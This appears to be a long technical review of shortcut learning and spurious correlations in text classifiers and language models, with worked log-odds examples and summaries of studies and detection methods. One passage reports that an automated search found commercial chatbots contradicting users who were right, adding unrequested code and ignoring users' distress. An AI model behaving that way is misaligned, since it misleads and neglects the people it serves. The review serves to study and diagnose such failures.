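Half of the posts are formal, so by Bayes' rule the odds that a post is formal are the product of four ratios, one for each piece of evidence. A careers topic is nine times as common among formal posts as among informal ones (0.9/0.1), so it multiplies the odds by 9, and a hobby topic divides them by 9. A formal cue multiplies the odds by 3 (0.75/0.25), and an informal cue divides them by 3. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

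$$\ln\frac{P(\text{formal}\mid x)}{P(\text{informal}\mid x)} = \pm 2.20 \pm 1.10 \pm 1.10 \pm 1.10$$

Each term is positive if its evidence favors "formal" and negative if it favors "informal". The best classifier outputs "formal" when the total is positive. With the usual loss function, the average loss is lowest when the model's outputs equal the true probabilities. Given enough data, ordinary training therefore pushes a model towards these weights.

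The topic counts as much as two style cues. The table gives the total in favour of the correct label, so a positive number means a correct answer.

| Cues that point to the right label | How often | Total if the topic is right | Total if the topic is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.2% | +5.49 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 42.2% | +3.30 | −1.10 |
| 1 | 14.1% | +1.10 | −3.30 |
| 0 | 1.6% | −1.10 | −5.49 |

On formal careers posts and informal hobby posts, the classifier makes a mistake only if all three cues are wrong, so its accuracy is 98.4%. On formal hobby posts and informal careers posts, it is right only if all three cues are right, which happens 42.2% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98.4% + 0.1 × 42.2%, or about 93%.

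A classifier that ignored the topic and took a majority vote of the cues would score 84.4% in every group. That would double the accuracy in the rare groups, but training wouldn't produce this classifier because its average accuracy is more than eight points lower.

With nine style cues of the same quality instead of three, the best classifier would be right on 83% of the posts in the rare groups. Making the three cues more reliable helps less at first. If each were right 85% of the time, all three would still be needed to outweigh the topic, and accuracy in the rare groups would rise only to 61%. Once each cue is more than 90% reliable, any two that agree outweigh the topic and the third cue combined, so the best classifier makes the same decisions with or without the topic. If the topic instead matched the label more than 96.4% of the time (27 times in 28), even three opposing cues of the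 original quality couldn't outweigh it. The best classifier would then use only the topic and have 0% accuracy in the rare groups.

Real cues also overlap. People who use slang tend to use contractions too, so three overlapping cues carry less information than three independent ones. If the three always occurred together, they would count as a single cue, and the classifier would always favor the topic.

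Recent theory reaches the same conclusion for broader classes of model. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on the correlated feature and its test loss, so some reliance can improve performance on data from the same source. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) proves, in a simplified setting, that kernel methods, a mathematically tractable family of learning algorithms, inevitably rely on such correlations if they generalise well. A method that only memorised its training examples would avoid this reliance, but it would be nearly useless on new examples.

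### When networks ignore the better evidence

The calculation assumes that the model gives every piece of evidence its proper weight, but networks don't always do this. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). They built artificial data in which they could control how hard each feature was to use. For the simple feature, one cut-off separated the two labels. For the harder features, the labels alternated across five or seven bands of values, so a network needed several cut-offs.

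When every feature predicted the label perfectly, the networks used only the simple one. Scrambling all the harder features had no effect on the networks' predictions, while scrambling the simple feature reduced their performance to chance. This held even with 249 harder features and one simple feature.

Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable, so that a classifier using only that feature could reach at most 95% accuracy, and left the seven-band features perfectly predictive. Six networks of different sizes still relied on the simple feature alone. They scored about 94–95% on test data, and about 50% when the researchers scrambled that feature. The same networks reached 100% when the simple feature was absent from the data, so they could learn the harder features. This failure is worse than the one in the forum calculation, because here the best classifier for the source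 would have ignored the simple feature.

How far this applies to text is uncertain. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple. That seems plausible for topic, since a single word like "salary" identifies it, whereas formality may depend on how a whole sentence fits together. But some signs of style are also simple, since "hey" is as easy to detect as "salary". Bands of numbers are also not much like anything in language. Later work has mainly made the idea more precise. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with a single hidden layer.

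### Memorising the exceptions

In the experiment with the unreliable feature, the networks reached 98–99.9% accuracy on their training data, although the feature they used allowed only 95%, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions. When a network can do this, its training loss gets close to zero, and further training does little to move it towards a better rule.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, examined how this depends on model size. They used the celebrity photographs and bird pictures from the opening section, and weighted the examples so that each group counted equally in training. On hair colour, the smallest model made errors on 25.6% of the test images in its worst group, while models large enough to fit every training image made errors on more than 60%. On the birds, the lowest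 worst-group error was 26.6%, from a small model, compared with 42.4% among models that fitted all the training data. Average accuracy improved with size in both tasks.

Their explanation is that large models tend towards solutions that require memorising fewer examples. In the forum data, a model that uses only the topic has to memorise 100 exceptions, while one that takes a majority vote of the three style cues has to memorise about 156, so a large model would tend to use the topic. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so when the weighting makes errors on them count more, it has to find a rule that also works for the exceptions.

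Simulations supported this account. Large models stopped doing worse than small ones when noise replaced the spurious features or when the groups were equal in size. But the finding that larger models do worse applies only to training that gives the rare groups extra weight. Under ordinary training, models of every size did badly on those groups. Using a small network is therefore not enough to protect the rare groups, and the study is better read as a warning about extra weighting than as an argument against large models.

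### How rare can a shortcut be?

In the forum example, every post contains the topic clue, but a shortcut can be much rarer and still have a large effect. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative. One "good" actor appeared only in positive training reviews and one "bad" actor only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily, and one of the four pairs was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They prepared about 10,000 test reviews, each in three versions that differed only in the actor's name.

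With each name in 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews (about 72), the average accuracy over the four pairs was:

| Test reviews | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. At a frequency of 1%, the classifier misclassified almost every review with a misleading name. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews, accuracy on negative reviews with the "good" actor fell by about 15 points for two pairs of actors and by less than one point for the other two.

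The association didn't have to be perfect either. Eshuijs and colleagues varied the names' purity, which is the share of an actor's reviews that have the expected label. At a frequency of 0.1% and a purity of 80%, a misleading name still lowered accuracy by 4 points.

This fits the log-odds calculation, in which a clue's weight depends on how reliable it is when it occurs, not on how often it occurs. A name with 80% purity has log-odds of 1.39, which is higher than the log-odds of a single style cue from the forum. If a name always appears with one label, its weight has no finite limit. Frequency matters mainly because the model needs enough examples to learn the association. A rare shortcut is also harder to notice, because a name in 0.3% of the held-out reviews can hardly affect the overall score.

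To find where in GPT-2 the effect arose, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with a planted actor's name, then replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for a neutral name. Replacing the outputs of a few attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, changed the prediction most. These heads were in the last layers. They used information that earlier layers, especially the first, had attached to the actor's name, and pushed the prediction towards one label. Transplanting only these signals into a review with a neutral name reproduced more than half of the accuracy drop on positive reviews. With the heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30.

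The researchers conclude that the model in effect determines the label before it has processed the whole review. When the names were rarer in training, more components were involved and the effect was harder to locate. The effect of topic would probably be harder to locate too, since many words indicate it.

Much larger language models can also learn a correlation from a small number of examples. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open chatbot whose developers published its training data. Of its roughly 940,000 training prompts, about 250 (less than 0.03%) asked about false inventions, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane, and the model answers corrected the mistake. Nobody had planted this correlation between the question format and a denial, but the chatbot then also denied true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin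 invented the lightning rod. When the researchers trained models with fewer of these examples, or added questions about real inventions with correct answers, the false denials became less common.

### Sentence structure and subject area

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, posted in September 2025, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether larger models resist a correlation between grammar and subject matter. They took facts from Wikipedia in four broad areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence structure, defined as a sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, took the form "X is generally understood to have a fundamental association with Y". They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 such sentences and tested whether the models could supply Y.

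| Model size (parameters) | Usual structure | Structure from another area | Usual structure, antonyms | Paraphrase with a new structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The largest model's score fell from 0.94 to 0.40 when a fact appeared in the structure of another area, a slightly bigger drop than the smallest model's. Larger models handled paraphrases better, as the last column shows, but the 13-billion-parameter model scored only 0.50 when the paraphrase came from another area. Replacing key words with their antonyms made almost no difference as long as the structure stayed the same. Shaib and colleagues take this as a sign that structure can override meaning.

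The experiment clearly shows that models of all three sizes learned the link. It's weaker evidence that they relied on it over better information, because the researchers deliberately made the sentences vague. In "X has an association with Y", Y could be a country, an employer or a genre. Apart from X itself, the form of the sentence was the main clue to which fact to give. For the same reason, replacing "association" with an antonym hardly changes which fact fits. Testing explicit wording, such as "X is located in", would show whether the models still followed the structure when the meaning pointed to a different fact.

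Shaib and colleagues also tested models that hadn't trained on the planted data. They used the prompt templates of FlanV2, a public collection of training tasks, and replaced words in each template with synonyms. They counted a template as familiar for a given example if the model had answered correctly with the original wording, and as unfamiliar otherwise. On classifying the sentiment of tweets, the results were:

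| Model | Familiar templates | Unfamiliar templates |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 |

On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the first three models lost between 0.15 and 0.31, and Llama 4 Maverick lost 0.03.

These drops may have little to do with grammar. The researchers sorted templates by whether the model answered correctly, then tested it on nearly the same wording. Any model sensitive to a prompt's wording will do better on templates it has already answered correctly, whatever the reason. OLMo-2 is the only one of the four models that the researchers could confirm had trained on these tasks, and they call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. They tested no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.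 The planted experiment is therefore much stronger evidence than the tests of finished models.

### Does scale help?

Larger pretrained models often rely less on shortcuts than smaller ones, but not consistently. Zhou and colleagues, whose experiment with formal and casual rewrites appeared in the opening section, provide the clearest comparison for style. They also rewrote texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and fine-tuned three Llama models as well as BERT. The table shows how many points of macro-F1 each model lost when the link between style and label reversed.

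| Model | Star ratings, register | Star ratings, author's style | Emotions, register | Emotions, author's style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 22 | 33 | 49 | 45 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3 | 5 | 36 | 31 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 10 | 13 | 36 | 34 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 25 | 8 | 31 | 37 |

The Llama models lost less than BERT in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but larger and newer Llama models were not reliably better than smaller and older ones. The bigger Llama 2 lost more than the smaller one on star ratings, and Llama 3 lost more than BERT when register predicted the rating.

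The forum calculation suggests why the pattern is mixed. A more capable model can detect more of the intended evidence, like going from three style cues to nine, and this reduces the influence of the correlated attribute. But it may also detect that attribute better, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that this could make better models more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts. If so, scale should help most with a shortcut that even a small model detects perfectly, such as a single word, and least with one that takes skill to recognise. Their results don't clearly confirm this. When the shortcut for star ratings was the word "honestly", the 13-billion-parameter model lost 56 points and the 7-billion-parameter one lost 4.

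An older result suggests that the training data may matter more than the model. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that pretrained models such as BERT were more robust because they generalised better from the few training examples that broke the correlation. When such examples were scarce, pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch. Pretraining may help a developer who has 100 formal hobby posts and informal careers posts, but it probably won't help one who has hardly any.

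In a newer experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on profiles of fictional people whose surnames predicted attributes such as their birthplace. The stronger this link was, the worse the models recalled facts about the people in the profiles, and the less often they answered "I don't know" when asked about anyone else. Larger models had the same problem. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning language models on data with weak or strong spurious correlations. Stronger correlations often, but not always, reduced performance, and no method was best on every task.

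Commercial models are much larger, and they also respond to irrelevant features of a prompt. Murray and colleagues used an automated search to find ordinary-looking prompts that set off an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right. They kept the 75 best candidates for each model and behaviour, and counted how many were real failures. The rates did not consistently fall with size across the three Claude 4.5 models, which Anthropic sells as small, medium and large. In that order, the rates were 52%, 39% and 9% for unwarranted contradictions, 28%, 15% and 32% for unnecessary computer code, and 12%, 91% and 39% for ignoring a user's distress or other needs. These rates come from a search for failures, so they are weak evidence of how often users would see one.

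The training data of these commercial models aren't public, so a spurious correlation is only a likely explanation for their failures. Murray and colleagues could examine the training data of Tülu 3, a chatbot that sometimes answered formally worded questions with unrequested computer code. The word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of these occurrences came from a single set of coding exercises. This is the same problem as in the forum example, except that the correlated attribute is formal style instead of topic.

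### Prompting instead of fine-tuning

A developer can also describe the task to a language model in a prompt instead of training it on the 1,000 labelled posts, so the model can't learn from them that 90% of the careers posts are formal. Research on models that match images to text gives this idea some support. *StarFT* (2025) describes how fine-tuning such models for a task makes them less robust to unfamiliar data, and attributes part of the loss to confounded decision rules learned during fine-tuning. Text classifiers may behave similarly, but this is not direct evidence about them.

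Prompting removes the correlations in the developer's own dataset but not those from earlier training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best often relied on spurious correlations. Wang and colleagues asked language models, including GPT-5, factual questions without fine-tuning them. The models were more confident, even when wrong, if the things named in the question and the answer often appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. Such overlap is only a rough measure of a spurious correlation, since it is also common when the answer is right.

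Adding labelled examples to the prompt can bring back the original problem. If every formal example is about careers, either formality or topic could explain the labels, just as in a classifier's training data from the forum posts. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that found that models pick up spurious correlations from examples in a prompt as well as from fine-tuning. Prompting is still worth trying when the labelled data are badly confounded, preferably with no examples or with examples from all four groups.

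## How can one tell that a classifier relies on a correlated attribute?

A high score on held-out data doesn't show which attribute a classifier uses. The opening section separated three claims: that an attribute correlates with the label, that a model's representation encodes it, and that the model's predictions depend on it. Tests for shortcuts differ in which of these claims they support, and the easiest ones to run mostly support the first.

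### Content-only baselines

A content-only baseline measures how well content predicts the label without style. The topic reader is such a baseline for the 1,000 forum posts, and it scores 90%. A classifier that also scores 90% could be relying entirely on topic, or it could be detecting formality. The baseline can't distinguish these cases because it measures how well topic predicts the label in the data, not which attribute the classifier uses. A baseline near 50% would be more conclusive, because a classifier couldn't then score high using topic alone.

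A developer can learn more by giving the trained classifier texts without their original style. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, did this with a classifier that identifies which of 203 researchers wrote an abstract. It finds the three most similar abstracts in a reference collection and picks the author who wrote most of them. A language model condensed each paper into bullet points and wrote a new abstract from them, without any information about the author. In other conditions, a fine-tuned model imitated the target author, or the paper was by someone else.

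| Paper | Writer of the abstract | Attributed to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| Target author's | The author | 53.2% |
| Target author's | Model imitating the author | 49.8% |
| Target author's | Model in its default style | 31.0% |
| Another author's | Model imitating the target author | 0.3% |
| Another author's | Model in its default style | 0.0% |

Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, so an accuracy of 31.0% is strong evidence that the classifier uses content, unless much of the author's wording survived in the bullet points. On 328 authors whose work was not in the training data, accuracy was 41.5% for real abstracts and 22.9% for style-neutral ones.

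Popp and colleagues caution against attributing 31 of the 53 points to content and the other 22 to style, because neither figure isolates one component. Content and style may each be enough to identify the same abstract, and text written by a model differs from the author's in ways unrelated to personal style. When they put three of the author's abstracts in the model's prompt and told it to copy the style, the score fell to 28.1%, below the score for the neutral abstracts.

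The 0.3% is also ambiguous, because the classifier may be unable to recognise an author's style on an unfamiliar subject, or the model may be unable to write in that style about such a subject. Testing the classifier on real texts by the same people on several topics avoids the second problem.

### Changed pairings at test time

*The Topic Confusion Task* (Altakrori, Cheung and Fung, 2021) builds such a test from Guardian articles by 12 writers, split into two groups of six. The classifier trains on, for example, the first group's articles about politics and the second group's articles about society, and is then tested on articles with the groups' topics swapped. It never receives the topic labels.

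Suppose a test article about society comes from a writer whose training articles were all about politics. A classifier that relies on topic will attribute the article to someone in the other group, because only that group wrote about society in training. Altakrori and colleagues call this a cross-group error. Choosing the wrong writer from the right group is a same-group error, which suggests that the classifier hasn't captured the writers' styles well enough. The table gives averages over 100 random arrangements of writers and topics. The last column comes from an ordinary cross-topic test, in which all the writers share a new test topic.

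| Classifier | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Ordinary cross-topic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of parts of speech | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 71.0% |
| Sequences of words | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 77.7% |
| BERT, one model per writer | 52.1% | 8.4% | 39.6% | 71.1% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 7.7% |

On the ordinary test, the BERT method and the classifier that uses parts of speech perform equally well, and the classifier that uses words outperforms both. Their results diverge when the topics are exchanged. The best classifier overall, at 83.3%, combined parts of speech and other measures of style with word sequences in which rarer words were masked.

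Some of the cross-group errors that Altakrori and colleagues attribute to the change of topic would occur anyway. A classifier that guesses at random, for example, makes a cross-group error half of the time. Each writer has five others in the same group and six in the other, so errors unrelated to topic should divide about five to six. For parts of speech, the same-group error rate of 11.5% would then correspond to a cross-group rate of about 14%, close to the observed 16.6%. For BERT, the expected cross-group rate is about 10%, but the observed rate was 39.6%. The calculation is rough, since a classifier misled by topic has fewer chances to make a same-group error, but the contrast between BERT and parts of speech is too large for this to explain.

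The test shows how a type of classifier behaves when topic completely separates two groups of writers in training, but not how much a classifier trained on a natural mix of topics relies on topic. It also requires writers who cover several subjects, and this test had only about ten articles per writer on each topic. Current language models might do better than the BERT method.

### The overlap parameter α

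Exchanging topics is an all-or-nothing change. In the Bible experiment from the opening section, Liu and colleagues varied the link between content and style in steps. They define an overlap parameter:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

C is the passage and S is the style label, here the translation. H measures uncertainty and I measures its reduction, as they did for topic and format on the web. α is 0 if the passage fully determines the translation and 1 if the passage gives no information about it.

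To reach a chosen α, they control how many passages the translations share. Take two translations with 100 passages each and a target of 0.4. The sampler puts the same 40 passages in both translations, 60 other passages only in the first, and another 60 only in the second. A text drawn at random from the 200 has a 40% chance of being a shared passage, which leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the translation. Otherwise the passage settles the matter and leaves none:

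$$H(S \mid C) = 0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0 = 0.4 \text{ bits}$$

Since H(S) is 1 bit, the passage removes 0.6 bits and α is 0.4. With k translations of equal size, H(S) is log₂ k and the remaining uncertainty is α log₂ k. The logarithms cancel, so the shared proportion of each translation's passages equals α for any k.

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa at six levels of overlap and tested each classifier at all six. With two translations, the accuracies in per cent were:

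| Trained at | Tested at 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9 | 82.2 | 63.8 | 56.2 | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| 0.2 | 88.5 | 94.7 | 81.5 | 67.0 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| 0.4 | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.5 | 82.8 | 74.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.6 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| 0.8 | 85.6 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 87.8 | 86.7 |
| 1 | 87.4 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 86.7 |

The opening section reported a fall from 94.9% to 55.3% between the two extremes. Most of that fall has already happened when the test overlap reaches 0.4. The classifier trained at α = 1 stays between 85.9% and 88.6% throughout.

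In the last column, sharing 20% of the passages raised accuracy at α = 1 from 55.3% to 65.4%. Sharing 80% worked as well as sharing all of them, so at least in this task, a developer didn't need a second version of every text.

The test sets may differ in difficulty, so columns aren't directly comparable. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each pair of overlap levels in both directions. They took the accuracy of the classifier trained at the higher overlap and tested at the lower one, and subtracted the accuracy of the classifier trained at the lower overlap and tested at the higher one. For the two extremes, the difference is 87.4 − 55.3, or about 32 points. With two to five translations, the classifier trained at the higher overlap was more accurate in more than 88% of such pairs. However, this evidence all comes from one model and one book, and forum posts, unlike that book, don't come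 in parallel translations.

Liu and colleagues treat two passages as either identical or different, however related their subjects are. By that definition, the 1,000 forum posts have an α of 0, because no post exists in both a formal and an informal version. We can extend the formula beyond their use by replacing the passage with the topic, T. A post's formality is uncertain by 1 bit before we know its topic, and afterwards by

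$$H(S \mid T) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Topic therefore removes 0.53 bits, and α is about 0.47.

We can't look up 0.47 in the table to predict how a forum classifier would behave, because a shortcut's accuracy can differ between datasets with the same α. In a Bible dataset with this α, a classifier that only recognised passages would be right on all of the unshared passages (53%) and half of the shared ones, for an accuracy of about 77%. The topic reader gets 90% on the forum posts. The accuracy depends on whether some texts lack the clue or every text has an imperfect one. α is safer for comparing versions of one dataset, such as the forum posts before and after the developer adds more formal posts about hobbies.

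### STEL-or-Content

Some developers build classifiers on a ready-made style representation, which should place texts in similar styles close together. Content leakage occurs when the representation also contains information about content. Wegmann and colleagues devised a test, STEL-or-Content, to measure whether style or content matters more in the representation.

Each test item has three sentences. The first might be "hey, is that job still going?" The second is a formal paraphrase, "I am writing to enquire whether the position remains open", and the third is informal but about something else, such as "gonna paint my trains this weekend". If the representation places the first sentence nearer to the third than to the paraphrase, style has outweighed content. The score is the share of items on which this happens, and a random choice would score 0.5.

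The items come from an earlier test, STEL, which covers formality, complexity, contractions and the use of digits in place of letters. In STEL, the representation has to match two sentences to two others by style, and their content doesn't help identify the right match. Wegmann and colleagues ran both tests on RoBERTa and on versions of it trained to place a post closer to another by the same author than to one by someone else. They drew the other person's post either at random, from the same subreddit, or from the same conversation, depending on the version.

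| Representation | STEL | STEL-or-Content |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without this training | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Other author's post chosen at random | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| From the same subreddit | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| From the same conversation | 0.71 | 0.42 |

RoBERTa encodes enough about style to match 80% of the STEL items, but content almost always outweighs style when the two conflict. Comparing posts from the same conversation reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The results also vary by kind of style. The last model preferred style on 69% of the formality items but only 4% of the contraction items, although it matched 99% of the contraction items in STEL.

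A representation could score 1 without encoding any style if it placed paraphrases far apart, so Wegmann and colleagues advise reading the result alongside other tests. Even an ideal style representation might score below 1. In each item, one sentence is only known to be more formal than its own paraphrase, so the formal paraphrase may be closer in style to the first sentence than the third sentence is.

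We can't predict from a low score how a classifier will behave either. The test compares overall distances, to which style may contribute little, but a classifier trained on the representation can give great weight to the few numbers that carry style. RoBERTa's 0.05 is evidence of content leakage, which means a classifier could use content. We would still need a test with changed pairings to find out whether it does.

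### Probes

A probe has a similar limitation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, f for formality and t for topic, and the classifier computes its output as 3f + 0t. A probe can read the topic perfectly from t, yet changing t never changes the classifier's output. The probe learns its own weights, so it can use information that the classifier gives no weight. In the tense experiment described in the opening section, Ravichander and colleagues found that trained networks retain information that is useless for their task.

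The probe in the Bible experiment used simple linear maps to match passages across translations, and its score was the share of correct matches. Liu and colleagues also ran it at different points during training. At the beginning, it matched passages well at every level of overlap, because RoBERTa already encoded content from its pretraining. The classifiers had not yet learned to tell the translations apart, so the probe was detecting content that they did not use to judge style. After 20 passes through the data, the score had fallen below 0.2 for the classifier trained at α = 1 but was still above 0.8 for the one trained at α = 0.

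This change over time is more informative than a single measurement. Content persisted where it helped predict the label and faded elsewhere, as we would expect if the second classifier used it.

A probe can fail even when the information is present, because the linear maps can miss information that a more flexible probe would find. By the end of training, the score at α = 1 was below 0.1, but this may still be above chance, which is one divided by the number of candidate passages.

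### Counterfactual edits

More direct evidence comes from changing one attribute of a text, leaving the others as they were, and checking whether the prediction changes. Such a rewrite is called a counterfactual edit.

Before language models could write such edits well, Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, used existing sentences instead. For a word that predicts the label, they searched for another sentence with nearly the same context but a different word. A positive phrase about a film "under the direction of spielberg" matched another positive one with "kevin" instead of "spielberg", which suggests that the name doesn't matter. A positive sentence with "refreshing" matched a negative one with "rare", which suggests that "refreshing" matters.

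Good matches are scarce, so Wang and Culotta trained a small second classifier on the comparisons and measures of match quality, using 200–300 words that people had marked as spurious or genuine. In tests, given one spurious and one genuine word, it ranked them in the right order 66–82% of the time. These rankings help a developer decide which words to distrust, but they show how words relate to the label, not how a particular classifier uses them. To examine a classifier's use of spurious words, Wang and Culotta compared its accuracy on sentences where such a word should mislead it, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, with its accuracy on sentences where the word should help.

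Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for suspicious patterns and then test each one with edits. On MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs from the opening section, the procedure works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives small batches from a sample of 5,000 training examples, without labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of computer code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains 'never', 'no' or 'not'". A second model checks the code, and the program merges near-duplicates. This reduced 625 proposals to 172.
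2. The program runs every rule on the examples and tests whether it predicts a label. A rule must raise the odds of the label at least 1.5 times, pass a significance test corrected for the number of rules, and do both again on a separate 30% of the examples. The procedure keeps the ten best.
3. The program then checks the trained classifier on examples where the pattern is present but the label is not the one it predicts. If the classifier still chooses the predicted label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the last step.
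4. GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and the second model judges the label without knowing what it should be. GPT-4o revises edits that fail.

The final measurement is the average change in the probability that the classifier assigns to the label y associated with the pattern:

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid \text{edited text}) - p(y \mid \text{original text})$$

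Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as confirmed if the average falls by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. They confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table lists five of them, with the change for BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences share more than two words | Follows | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both |
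| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The fourth pattern shows why counting isn't enough. It is equally common in the data whichever model trains on them, but removing it had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Ravuru and Srivastava also interpret the last row as a strong correlation that the models don't use, but this is less certain. BERT's average change was as large as for some confirmed patterns, and with only 27 edited texts, the test had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size.

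Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the procedure on two collections of film reviews. The patterns were words such as "awful" and "superb", and they had enough texts to test 13 of them. None was confirmed, and the average changes were below one point. They expected this, because such words express what the label measures. The classifier may still use "awful", but an edit that removes the word must keep the review negative by expressing the same opinion in other words, and the classifier recognises those too. The test detects dependence on a particular wording when the meaning stays fixed, which is usually what a developer looking for shortcuts wants to know.

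One can also search the data for correlated attributes without using a classifier. In preference data for reward models, responses to safety prompts had about 25 times the odds of being preferred if they contained apologetic language. In another part of the data, responses of more than 300 words had about six times the odds of being rejected. A reward model trained or tested on this data may or may not use these correlations.

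### Using the confirmed patterns to repair the classifier

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the rules to sort training texts into groups and retrained the classifiers. On CivilComments, the collection of news-site comments, six of the ten rules contained identity terms, which covered all eight standard identities except "male" and "female". With deep feature reweighting, which retrains only a network's last layer on balanced groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% with the same method and identity labels from human annotators, so the automatic rules did about as well without those labels. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

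The edits themselves contributed little to this gain. A stricter test, which removed one pattern at a time, confirmed nine of the ten for BERT. Using only those nine gave a worst-group accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 70.7% for all ten, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Finding good candidates mattered more. Replacing the rules with the ten single words most closely tied to the labels, all of them insults, gave only 64.8%.

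Knowing which patterns a classifier relies on isn't enough to tell which remedy will work. The same retraining method failed on MNLI, where BERT's worst-group accuracy fell from 62.1% to 37.9%. Training the classifier alongside a small model that is given only the suspect patterns worked better there, raising BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading clue.

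### What else an edit changes

The edits' main weakness is that they can change more than the pattern. In Ravuru and Srivastava's example about temples in Nepal, the original second sentence is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may be pagodas because "no one" knows the style. In the edited version, the temples "cannot" be pagodas because the style is "unknown". The edit counts as removing negation because "cannot" isn't on the rule's list of words, but the sentence is still negative. If the classifier's prediction changes, the cause could be the missing "no", the different sentence structure or the new vocabulary.

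A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 clearly kept the correct label. For MNLI, 45 of 50 did. The other five were borderline, such as one that softened "never" to "rarely". Even a few such edits matter because the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten weakened a contradiction enough to lower the probability of the correct label by 50 points, the average would fall by five points even if the classifier used no shortcut. That is more than the three-point threshold and most of the 7.9-point effect measured for negation.

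When patterns occur together, the editing model usually removes all of them at once, and the procedure attributes the whole effect to each one. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore describe each measured effect as an upper bound. On CivilComments, removing derogatory words such as "idiot" lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 66 points, the largest effect they measured. This pattern is probably not spurious, since an insult expresses toxicity much as "awful" expresses a negative opinion.

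Topic and style are harder to test than single words. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their procedure can't detect them, because nobody can write "is about careers" or "is formal" as an exact rule. For the forum classifier, the procedure might propose "contains 'salary' or 'interview'", which covers only part of the topic. The developer would have to choose the attribute in advance and rewrite, for example, a formal post about a vacancy as an equally formal post about model railways. Such an edit replaces most of the content words, so many other attributes could change too.

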